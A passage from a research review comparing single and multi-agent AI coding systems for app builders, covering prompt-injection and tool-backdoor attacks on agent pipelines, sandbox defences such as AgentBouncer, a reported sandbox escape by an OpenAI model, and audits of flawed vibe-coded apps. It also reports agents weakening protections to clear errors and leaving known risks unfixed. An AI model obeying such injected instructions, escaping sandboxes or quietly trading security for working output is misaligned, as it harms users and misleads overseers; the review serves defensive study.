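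The test system had a manager agent and several specialists. On 100 sets of database tasks and 100 tasks for mixed teams, the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents did their normal work about as well as before. On a harder set of tasks, the success rate fell to between 51% and 77%, mainly because the agents often failed to follow the instructions. Only 25 of the tasks for mixed teams involved improving existing code, and none asked for a new application.

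The attacker must supply several tools, word the user's request so that the right agent calls the right tool, and afterwards be able to read every agent's memory and run code. The attack almost never worked when Zhu and colleagues left the request unchanged. Someone with this much access could probably steal the data more simply, but this method hides the attack from checks that inspect one tool or agent at a time.

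A related attack stays hidden in the same way but needs less access. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) combined tools that were each harmless alone, and scanners that checked the tools one at a time flagged none of the 32. The attacks succeeded in 72.9% of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.5% with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Which findings carry over to app builders

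None of the four attacks in the table was tested on a hosted app builder. Whether they would work there depends more on what the agents can read and run than on how many agents there are.

| Attack | Agents in the test | What an app builder would need for the attack to work |
|---|---|---|
| False error message (Triedman and colleagues) | Several | Agents that read outside pages or files and can have code run |
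| False repair advice (Fu and colleagues) | One in the main tests | A connection to an outside service that an attacker controls |
| Poisoned project (*Beyond the Payload*) | One | An imported project or template |
| Backdoor divided among tools (Zhu and colleagues) | A manager and several specialists | Several hostile tools, a steered request and access to the agents' memories |

Fu and colleagues also ran small tests with more agents. When ten agents working independently used the same hostile server, it compromised 85% to 99% of them on average, depending on the model. In another test, a compromised agent wrote the malicious instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file and then wrote the instruction into another file for the next agent. The instruction survived all five hand-overs in the test. It could spread the same way in a pipeline whose agents share a project folder.

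### Isolation and least privilege

Written instructions are the easiest defence to add. Even when the agents had a general warning that error messages might be unsafe, the CARI attacks succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable harmless requests.

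Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating software written by agents as possibly compromised and limiting what it can reach. One way is isolation, which means running the software in a sandbox or container, an environment separated from the rest of the machine. Another is least privilege, which means giving the software only the permissions that the task requires. For example, a malicious package cannot steal a hosting password from the BMI calculator's container if no password is stored there, and a reverse shell cannot reach the attacker if the container can contact only approved addresses.

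Isolation does not protect data that the agents need inside the container. Triedman and colleagues had CrewAI agents compile a profile of the user from stored personal data and send it out. This worked in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and the route. A build also needs to fetch packages, and the connection it uses can give an agent a way out of the sandbox. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied packages. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outgoing connections and access to live credentials would have contained this breach.

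Sandboxes can still be very effective against known attacks. The sandbox in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* reduced the average attack success rate to 0.8%. The difficulty is choosing rules that let the agent do its work.

### AgentBouncer

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, try to solve this problem by making some of the rules depend on the task. Their system intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A denied request never takes effect, even if it comes from deep inside a tool that looked harmless.

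Most requests are routine, and a list of 60 general permissions covers nearly all of them. A language model, the arbiter, decides the rest. It receives the user's task, the agent's current action and the agent's stated reason for it, then assesses whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The arbiter should deny anything unsafe. If the need is unclear, it should allow the request only when confident it is safe. AgentBouncer stores the decisions for reuse within the same task, so an average task required 7.8 new decisions out of about 28,000 requests. A separate component checks the address and content of web requests.

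Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with four routes of attack to make 340 attack instances. The routes were an instruction added to the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned project. In each instance, a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna was trying to fix a real bug. The attacks succeeded in 99.41% of instances without a defence and in 10.59% (36 of 340) with the AgentBouncer defence. With AgentBouncer, the success rate was 7.06% for malicious tools and for poisoned projects, 12.94% for added instructions, and 15.29% for scripts already on the machine.

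The next table compares AgentBouncer with the other defences tested. The last column gives the share of bugs the agent fixed when there was no attack.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The opening request | 84.12% | 75.29% |
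| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each action, before it starts | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift | Whether each action fits a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they take effect | 10.59% | 72.94% |

LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's legitimate work. AgentSentinel often recognised an attack too late. When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and denied everything outside the 60 permissions, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.24% of the bugs.

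AgentBouncer affected ordinary work mostly by slowing it down. An average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and its model fees rose by USD 0.0036, or 38%. AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. The extra 48 seconds would matter little in a long build, though the overhead might differ for an app builder that creates a whole application instead of fixing one bug.

Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The arbiter also does not receive the text that a program writes to a file. This is a serious limit for software pipelines, because adding spyware to the BMI calculator looks like any other edit to its source code. AgentBouncer can protect the build machine, but it would probably not keep malicious code out of the finished application if that code did nothing during the build. The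 attack goals came from an existing collection, so the results do not show how well the arbiter would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### What a non-programmer can choose

Customers of a hosted app builder have little control over these protections. The provider runs the build machine, so it decides how to isolate it, which addresses it can contact and whether anything checks its system calls. A customer cannot add AgentBouncer because it has to be connected to the program that runs the agent. Triedman and colleagues argue that those who deploy such systems should be responsible for their users' safety, and on a hosted service the provider is almost the only party that can take that responsibility.

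She can still limit what enters the build by connecting only the tools she needs and importing no projects from strangers, which gives an attacker fewer ways in. She can test the calculator with invented weights, and if it needs an outside service, she can look for an API key with few permissions and a low spending limit. These precautions require no programming, and they reduce what an attacker could steal even if the provider's isolation fails.

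Permission requests are less useful to people who cannot read code. Claude Code, for example, normally shows a command and waits for approval before running it, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. This helps a programmer who can recognise a suspicious command, but other users have to rely on the agent's explanation. An agent that has accepted false repair advice may present the harmful command as the repair.

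## Single models and groups of models compared without an attacker

Most people who ask an app builder for a BMI calculator will never face an attacker inside the pipeline. Whether the service uses one model or a group of agents may still affect how many ordinary vulnerabilities the calculator has.

A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks and computing budget on both sides. A coder and a reviewer need at least two model calls, but a single model could also use two calls, to check its own work or to write a second version. If the pair produces safer code than a model that answers once, the extra call may be the reason.

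### Static analysis, voting and debate

*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of producing short programs in C and Python. The requests came from SecLLMEval, a set of 112 that several models had often answered with insecure code, and SecLLMHolmes, a set of 106 based on known examples of vulnerable code. Four older models (CodeLlama, Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) wrote the programs, and GPT-4o made some of the repairs. A program counted as secure if CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found no vulnerability in it.

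| Arrangement | Uses CodeQL during the build? | Secure, first set | Secure, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, baseline | No | about 48% | about 79% |
| One model, best of the four (CodeLlama) | No | 60.7% | 88.7% |
| One model checks and repairs | No | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| Models check one another's code | No | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| Models vote on whether code is secure | No | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Models debate | No | 68.8% | 78.3% |
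| Several models write, CodeQL selects | Yes | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| One model writes, GPT-4o repairs | Yes | 77.7–82.1% | 86.8–94.3% |
| Several write, one repairs if needed | Yes | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Several write, several repair | Yes | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| Several write, CodeQL selects, models cross-check | Yes | 97.3% | 99.1% |

Sabir and colleagues report gains of up to 47 percentage points over a single model. These gains appear to be measured against the baseline in the first row, which is probably an average of the four models. CodeLlama alone did much better than this baseline. On the first set, cross-checking scored 10 points higher than CodeLlama, debate scored 8 points higher, and voting scored 4 points lower. On the second set, every arrangement without CodeQL scored at least 9 points lower than CodeLlama alone, so choosing the best model would have helped more than having the models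 confer.

Static analysis made a larger and more consistent difference, probably because the models were poor at finding flaws. In a separate test with labelled vulnerabilities, accepting a warning from any one of four models caught 42% of the flaws, but only 16% of the warnings were correct. With majority voting, about half the warnings were correct, but judging by the reported scores, the group found fewer than a third of the flaws. The models were much better at repairs, fixing about 70% of the 59 vulnerabilities that CodeQL had identified for them.

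The results probably overstate how secure the programs were from the arrangements that used CodeQL, because CodeQL also graded the finished programs. These arrangements could remove the flaws that CodeQL detects before grading, and flaws it cannot detect were not counted. The results also depended on the choice of scanner. Bandit, a simpler scanner for Python, found no problems in the 74 Python programs from the combined arrangement in the last row, while CodeQL found problems in one or two. Sabir and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so a repair that deleted a vulnerable feature could count as a success.

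The differences among the best arrangements are small. On the second set, the combined arrangement produced 105 secure programs out of 106, one more than letting CodeQL select from several versions.

In a further comparison, a single model with a repair step did slightly better than a group of three small models on the first set but much worse on the second. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote insecure code for 12.5% of the first set. With CodeQL and a repair step, this fell to 2.7%, compared with 3.6% for the group. On the second set, the repair step left GPT-OSS's rate at 27.4%, compared with 1.9% for the group.

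All the arrangements received the same requests, but they did not all use the same models or have equal computing budgets. The simplest cost less than USD 0.10 per program and the most elaborate about USD 0.35. A CodeQL check took 136 seconds on average, while a model call took less than three seconds. Sabir and colleagues deliberately left out repeated attempts by a single model, which would have shown whether the benefit came from using different models or from trying again.

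### One security analyst or seven

*Communicative Agents for Code Security* (Brnák, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, compares three arrangements, keeping the model the same throughout each comparison. In the simplest, the model answered once. In the second, an analyst agent checked the code for security flaws and returned it to the coder with comments. The third had seven analysts, each responsible for one type of flaw, such as unchecked input or careless error handling, and another agent that combined their findings. Work stopped when the agent in charge called the code safe, or after three rounds.

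Brnák used two collections of Python tasks written to test for vulnerabilities, one with 29 requests and the other, SecurityEval, with 121. Each arrangement answered every request three times. The table gives the share of valid programs in which at least one of three scanners (Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep) found a vulnerability. The agents never received the scanners' reports, so this study avoids the main weakness in Sabir and colleagues' grading.

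| Model and task collection | One model | Coder and one analyst | Coder and seven analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 29 requests | 94.3% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, 29 requests | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecurityEval | 63% | 42% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, SecurityEval | 57% | 39% | 32% |

Both groups produced less vulnerable code than the single model in all four comparisons. Using seven analysts instead of one helped with Qwen but not with Llama.

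The tasks and the coder's basic instructions were also the same, but the single model answered in one call, while the coder and one analyst could use six calls and the largest group 27. The single model was told to write concise code, with no mention of security, whereas the analysts' instructions were all about security. The experiment therefore shows that checking for security flaws helps, but not that a separate agent has to do the checking.

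A better instruction to a single model might provide part of the benefit of using a group. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that one sentence asking for good security practice substantially improved the code of agents working alone. The code improved for all three recent models they tested.

More rounds of feedback did not always help. In Brnák's early trials, some runs never finished because the coder kept fixing one flaw and introducing another. Even with the limit of three rounds, the groups sometimes added a vulnerability to a program that the single model had written safely. Brnák checked that the code was valid Python but not that it met the request.

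### Vulnerable code that passes its tests

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026) use "silent failure" to mean code that passes its functional checks but is still vulnerable. A BMI calculator, for example, can pass every test of its arithmetic and still let visitors read one another's results.

One study compared four multi-agent systems (MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder) with three single-agent systems (Mini SWE-agent, Aider and OpenHands) on the same 150 Python tasks. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini. Eighty-five of the tasks came from SecurityEval, and the other 65 required repairing publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

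The researchers first checked that the code was valid Python and passed the available functional checks. They then looked for vulnerabilities using Bandit and a risk score that rises when a program has both outside input and a dangerous operation. Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 passed the functional checks but raised a security warning. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 22 that the researchers rated critical.

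In one case, an agent had to repair code that inserted a user's input into a system command. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Bai and colleagues report counts that allow a rough comparison of the two types of system, though they do not give a failure rate for either. The percentages below are shares of the planned runs, 600 for the multi-agent systems and 450 for the single agents. Twenty runs produced no usable result, too few to change the comparison much.

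| Silent failure | Multi-agent systems | Single agents |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary protection is missing | 54 (9.0%) | 28 (6.2%) |
| A protection is incomplete | 20 (3.3%) | 16 (3.6%) |
| The agents added a new vulnerability | 41 (6.8%) | 11 (2.4%) |
| Total | 115 (19.2%) | 55 (12.2%) |

The higher total does not prove that the multi-agent systems wrote less secure code overall. Code that failed a functional check could not count as a silent failure, so a system that often produced broken programs would look better by this measure. Bai and colleagues also chose later tasks partly to find more examples of certain failures. All the systems had the same time limit, but the researchers did not equalise token use.

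A plausible explanation for the difference in new vulnerabilities is that creating a whole project in response to a small request leaves more places for mistakes. ChatDev and MetaGPT often produced extra files, such as settings and build scripts, and some of the new vulnerabilities were in those files. All 27 new vulnerabilities that first appeared in the design came from these two systems.

Reviewer agents rarely flagged the confirmed flaws. In one run, the planner did not specify that users should be able to open files only from a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was complete. However, the researchers examined only flaws that survived to the end. Reviewers may have caught many others, so the 170 cases can't be used to estimate how often review works.

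On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of vulnerability in their code. These cases account for 107 of the 170 silent failures. One likely reason is that the systems share a model, but the tasks may also have made these errors more likely, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Repairs that change too much

Extra changes also caused trouble in a study of software repairs by Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025). They examined code written for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects. They counted a vulnerability only if the repair introduced it, at least two of three scanners flagged the file, and a researcher confirmed the flaw by hand. The table covers the 2,294 problems that every model and framework attempted.

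| Who wrote the repairs | New vulnerabilities | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| The projects' developers | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 11 |
| AutoCodeRover, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| SWE-agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 4 |

Even OpenHands introduced confirmed vulnerabilities in fewer than 0.5% of the problems. The rates in Brnák's thesis are far higher, partly because his requests were meant to provoke insecure code and a warning from one scanner was enough to count as a vulnerability.

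OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, while AutoCodeRover introduced three using the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same problems. The model alone therefore does not explain the difference. However, three repairs account for 35 of the 44 vulnerabilities, and one of those repairs was more than 500,000 lines long. These few extreme cases are too little evidence to blame a particular feature of OpenHands.

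Sajadi and colleagues themselves warn that these results do not rank single models against agent frameworks. The models and computing budgets differed, and the models working alone received exactly the files that the developers had changed, while the frameworks had to find them. The results also do not compare one agent with several, because Bai and colleagues class both OpenHands and Mini SWE-agent, a small relative of SWE-agent, as single-agent systems.

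On the full collection of about 21,000 problems, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 by the developers. Vulnerable repairs tended to change more files. Most of Llama's vulnerable repairs were for bug reports that lacked code examples, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the problem. A one-sentence request for a new application leaves out similar details, although the researchers did not test such requests.

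### Copying flaws from existing code

The most common silent failure, in 42 of the 170 cases, was leaving in place a dangerous function that the agents had found in the existing code. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, show that agents also copy such flaws into new code. They assigned a single agent to each task. Within each comparison, they kept the model, task and instructions the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

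The first experiment had 96 tasks, each asking for the server side of a web application. The project folder contained either no other applications or up to five finished ones, in secure or insecure versions. The new application did not depend on them. It counted as a success only if it passed all functional tests and withstood a set of prepared attacks. Across GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, insecure existing applications lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

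The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. An agent had to fill in missing code where the project had once had a memory-safety flaw, an error that can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. Similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version and mostly insecure in the other. All five models had a lower success rate in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

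The effect was probably so much larger because the agents needed the surrounding code for these tasks. Sun and colleagues also selected places with similar code nearby, so the average gap in everyday projects may be smaller. In the first experiment, insecure neighbouring code had little effect when the new application could not have the same kind of flaw.

Instructions changed the effect but did not remove it. Asking agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to 39–55 points. A warning about existing bugs or a general reminder about security narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure version and 68% of the time in the insecure one. In the first experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so it seems to make agents rely less on existing code in general.

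Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review flawed code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. The agents seldom warned about flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 gave such warnings most often, in 11.8% of its flawed results, and three of the five models never gave one.

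A separate review step could therefore catch many copied flaws, even if the agent that wrote the code also reviews it. But the test included only flawed code, so it does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms.

An app builder's first version of an application may set the pattern for later ones. If the BMI calculator lets any visitor read the stored weights, a food diary added next month might expose its entries too. Sun and colleagues expect flaws to accumulate in this way, but they tested only one change at a time. Flaws can also arise from a sequence of tasks when no single task shows them, and the benchmark MOSAIC-Bench focuses on these.

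### Does the number of agents matter?

None of the five studies isolates the number of agents.

| Study | Same model? | Same tasks? | Same computing budget? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabir and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | One model and several |
| Brnák | Yes | Yes | No | One model, two agents and nine agents |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Time limit only | Three single-agent and four multi-agent systems |
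| Sajadi and colleagues | No | Yes, for the 2,294 problems | No | Models alone and agent frameworks |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Same settings | One agent with different surrounding code |

Brnák found fewer vulnerabilities with groups of models than with single models, while Bai and colleagues counted more. The agents' jobs may explain the difference. Brnák added agents whose only task was to find security flaws. Bai and colleagues added planners, architects and general reviewers, and gave their multi-agent systems no extra security instructions. Bowers and colleagues' experiments with tampered code also suggested that a reviewer does better when it is told to look for security problems.

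These studies support specific checks more strongly than larger teams. Static analysis helped whether one model or several wrote the code, and with Llama a single security analyst did as well as seven. To measure the effect of the number of agents, researchers would have to give one model the same security instructions and 27 calls as Brnák's largest group, let it review its own work, and compare the results. Until someone does this, the number of agents in an app builder is a poor guide to how secure its applications are.

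## Audits of deployed applications

Audits examine software that people have put online, so they give a better idea of the risks visitors face than controlled comparisons do. Researchers choose the tasks in those comparisons, often because the tasks tend to provoke insecure code. Deng and colleagues examined the source code of 200 live applications. The security company RedAccess covered far more applications in May 2026, but it looked for data that anyone with a browser could reach.

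### Two versions of one audit

Deng and colleagues first published their audit in June 2026 and revised it in late August or later. The revision changed many of the figures.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded applications identified | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Minimum share of the work done by AI | 85% | 90% |
| Live applications audited | 200 | 200 |
| Raw reports of possible flaws | 9,353 | 11,150 |
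| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Applications with at least one vulnerability | 90% | 91.0% |
| Share of vulnerabilities rated high or critical | 76.7% | 65.77% |

The share of applications with at least one vulnerability barely changed in the revised version, so that finding seems fairly robust. The severity ratings are less stable, since the share of vulnerabilities rated high or critical fell by 11 percentage points. Even so, about 780 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities are rated high or critical, nearly four per application.

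### How the researchers found the applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces of Claude Code and Lovable. In the first version, the search produced 74,800 candidate projects. They then removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and projects that were very small or extremely large, which left 37,962.

Finally, the researchers estimated how much of each project AI had written. Many coding agents sign their changes, and the researchers counted every signed change as AI's work. For unsigned changes, they relied on stylistic signs such as emojis, tidy bullet points and unusually detailed descriptions. These signs are less reliable, because a programmer who wrote the code herself might have asked a model to write only the description.

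The typical application in the first version had 8,351 lines of code in 101 files, and its first and last changes were 9.8 days apart. About 94% were web applications, and nearly 12% of those had a working public address. Deng and colleagues drew their 200 sites at random from these 1,170 live sites.

The live sites seem to be unusually large projects. In the sample, 91 of the 200 applications had more than 20,000 lines, while only a tenth of the whole collection had more than 22,714. The researchers may, however, have counted lines differently for the sample and the collection.

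All the code came from public repositories, so the sample excludes applications with unpublished code, such as a BMI calculator that a customer builds on Lovable and never copies to GitHub. It is unclear whether these applications are safer. People who publish code may know more about programming and take more care, but publishing also exposes any password left in the code, and some of the confirmed vulnerabilities were of this kind.

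### From raw reports to confirmed vulnerabilities

Deng and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, audit each application twice, once with each of two sets of security instructions. The four audits of each application took an average of nearly ten minutes and about ten million tokens apiece.

Four auditors often report the same flaw in different words, so most raw reports are not separate vulnerabilities. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged the duplicates and removed reports that nobody could act on, which reduced 9,353 reports to 1,934 candidates. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point in the code and tried to confirm the flaw with a harmless test on the live site, which left 1,513 candidates. Two of the researchers then checked each of these independently and confirmed the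 1,471 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

The two researchers rejected only 42 candidates, fewer than 3%, so AI did nearly all of the filtering. Their check makes false alarms less likely, but it could not recover flaws that the agents had missed or wrongly discarded. Deng and colleagues also compared their method with a human analysis and a set of known vulnerabilities, and concluded that the method probably missed few flaws. Claude Code had written many of the applications it audited, so it might have overlooked the same flaws in both roles. The second auditor reduces this problem but does not remove it.

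Counts without such checks can be far higher. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one AI scanner on seven vibe-coded prototypes of at most 6,000 lines each. It reported 970 security issues, or at least 23 per thousand lines. In the first version of the audit by Deng and colleagues, the smallest applications had the most confirmed vulnerabilities for their size, averaging 1.62 per thousand lines. The prototypes may have been less secure, but false alarms and repeated reports probably explain much of a difference this large.

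A commercial scan came closer to the academic audit's rate of critical vulnerabilities. According to TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*, the security company Escape.tech reported more than 2,000 critical vulnerabilities in 1,400 vibe-coded applications, or about 1.4 each. The first version of the academic audit has 294 in 200 applications, or about 1.5 each. The two groups may define "critical" differently, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

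### The main types of flaw

In the revised version, the vulnerabilities are concentrated in three types.

- Broken access control means that a visitor can read or change things that should be off limits, such as another user's weight history.
- Injection means that the program treats a visitor's input as part of its own code or commands. If the calculator displays a user's name without cleaning it first, an attacker could enter a script as a name and have it run in other people's browsers.
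- Authentication failures are faults in how the program establishes who a visitor is.

In the first version, broken access control was also the most common category, making up 36% of all vulnerabilities and appearing in 75.5% of the applications. Cryptographic failures, which include exposed passwords and keys, made up 20.7% of vulnerabilities, injection 17.7%, and authentication failures 9%.

About 83% of the access control flaws were in code that runs on the server. The owner of a vibe-coded site has little reason to look there, because the pages can look and work exactly as she wanted despite the flaws.

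Small applications had fewer vulnerabilities in total but more per line of code. Those with up to 2,000 lines averaged about two each, while those with more than 100,000 lines averaged about 13. A simple BMI calculator is therefore likely to have fewer vulnerabilities than a large online shop, but it may still have some.

Deng and colleagues compared these rates with OWASP's figures for web applications in general, most of which predate vibe coding, and found differences of up to 20 times. For broken access control, their rate was 75.5% and OWASP's was 3.74%. The comparison almost certainly exaggerates the difference. OWASP's percentages appear to be averages over the many specific flaws in a category, whereas Deng and colleagues counted any application with at least one. Their four audits per application were probably also more thorough than much of the testing behind OWASP's data.

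Deng and colleagues' figures are good evidence that live vibe-coded applications often have serious flaws. It is still an open question whether people would have written safer applications in the same ten days, because the study had no sample of human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose to put through the same audit.

### Eight ways to end up with a flaw

To find out why the flaws arose, two of the researchers read the faulty code, the changes that had introduced it and any nearby comments. They described the cause of each flaw in their own words, then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes in three classes. Memory defects arise when an agent loses track of a security task during the project. Objective defects arise when an agent puts a working or impressive result ahead of security. Knowledge defects arise when neither the agent nor the user recognises what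 security requires.

The shares in the table are from the first version.

| Class | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A new protection covers some parts of the program but not others | 12.6% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 6.9% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design suits a demonstration but not real use | 16.1% |
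| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a protection | 14.5% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that nobody asked for | 43.9% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist | 0.6% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions ask for something unsafe, and the agent complies | 0.7% |
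| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The application is safe only if the user completes a further step | 4.6% |

In one deployed application, the agent added a key check to new functions but left 11 older ones without one. In another, a function called "encrypt" only encoded login tokens in a form anyone can reverse, with a comment that this was for a demonstration. A third called an encryption function that does not exist. Every call failed, but the program handled the error and kept running, so the secrets stayed unencrypted.

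User-dependent security caused few vulnerabilities, but 95.6% of them were of high or critical severity. In one case, the application saved copies of its database in the project folder and relied on the user to keep them out of the public repository. The user published them, exposing people's email addresses and scrambled passwords.

In the revised version, knowledge defects account for 63.4% of vulnerabilities, objective defects for 23.1% and memory defects for 13.5%. In the first version, the shares were 49.9%, 30.6% and 19.5%. The ranking is the same, but the share of knowledge defects rose by more than 13 points, which suggests that the exact shares depend heavily on the sample and on the researchers' judgement.

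The labels also depend on what the agent wrote down. If the agent left a comment saying it would add a password check but never added one, the flaw counts as a forgotten obligation. Without the comment, the same missing check would look like a hidden security rule. Deng and colleagues similarly note that they could recognise insecure instructions only where these survived in the project. The largest category may therefore contain many flaws that had other causes.

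The researchers do not report how many agents built each application, so the audit cannot show whether the number of agents affects these failures. They found that the causes ranked in a similar order for applications associated with different coding products (a correlation of .86), so the pattern is not specific to one product.

### A login that never checked the password

The researchers' example of a forgotten obligation is a route, the piece of server code that handles one kind of request. This one handled sign-ins. When a user filled in the form, the browser sent an email address and a password to the server, and the code then did three things:

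1. It read the email address and the password from the request.
2. It looked up the account with that email address in the database.
3. It logged the visitor in to that account.

Between the second and third steps, the server should have compared the password with the one on record, which a safe system stores only in scrambled form, and turned the visitor away if they did not match. It could not, because the database had no field for passwords. The agent left a comment saying that the check should be added once the field existed, and wrote "For now, just log them in." The application went online with neither the field nor the check.

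Anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user with any password. This required no technical skill, and email addresses are rarely secret.

The owner could easily have missed the flaw, because her own address and password let her in just as a working login would. To notice it, she would have had to enter a wrong password on purpose.

A search of the code for unfinished tasks before publication would have found the comment. Professional teams often run such a search, but vibe coding frequently leaves it out, and here the only record of the danger was a code comment that a non-programmer would not read. In the first version, Deng and colleagues rated 89.2% of the vulnerabilities from forgotten obligations as high or critical severity, and many of them, like this one, let visitors past a login or a permission check.

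### Can better prompts, models or harnesses help?

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the same flaws would return under different conditions. In the first version of the test, they chose 15 confirmed vulnerabilities, five from each of three applications. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent to rebuild the same feature, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

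The baseline used Claude Code with its standard settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a request worded as a non-expert might word it. Each of the seven other conditions differed from the baseline in one way. Each condition had three attempts per vulnerability, for 45 runs per condition and 360 in all. The table shows how many runs reintroduced the vulnerability.

| Change from the baseline | All (of 45) | Memory (of 15) | Objective (of 15) | Knowledge (of 15) |
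|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Larger model (Claude Opus 4.7) | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Professional request with technical details | 25 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Request for well-structured code | 15 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
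| Request to review the changes | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced the rate the most, from 40% to 13%. Asking the agent to review its own changes reduced it to 18%, and adding security instructions to the harness reduced it to 22%. Someone with no technical knowledge can make either request.

A technically detailed request raised the rate to 56%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgement about security. The breakdown only partly fits this explanation, because knowledge defects became less frequent. Perhaps the details supplied some of the missing knowledge but also drew the agent's attention away from whatever the request left out.

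The choice of model made little difference overall. Opus did much better than Sonnet on knowledge defects but worse on objective defects, where it reintroduced the flaw in 10 of 15 runs. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has more security knowledge but is no less likely to take shortcuts. However, all five vulnerabilities in each class came from a single application, so the difference may come from the applications rather than the type of defect. The numbers are also small. The researchers single out the production request as the best remedy for memory defects, but the flaw still returned in two runs instead of three, and the added security instructions did equally well.

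One flaw recurred under nearly every condition. When asked to connect an application to an outside account, the agent stored the access token unencrypted in the database in 17 of 24 runs. Opus did so every time. Only the production request prevented the flaw in all three attempts. Two of the 15 flaws never recurred under any condition, so some of the original mistakes may have been chance errors in a particular session.

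In 32% of the runs in which the flaw returned, the agent's record showed that it had recognised the risk. The agent often wrote a warning or a recommendation in a comment but left the code unsafe. Such a warning is of little use when nobody reads the code. An app builder could show these comments to the user in plain language before the application goes online.

The researchers replayed only situations that had already produced a flaw, so the 40% baseline does not estimate how often vibe coding produces flaws in general. They also checked only for the original flaw or a similar one. A request for production-ready code may produce a longer program with new flaws elsewhere, which this test would not have counted.

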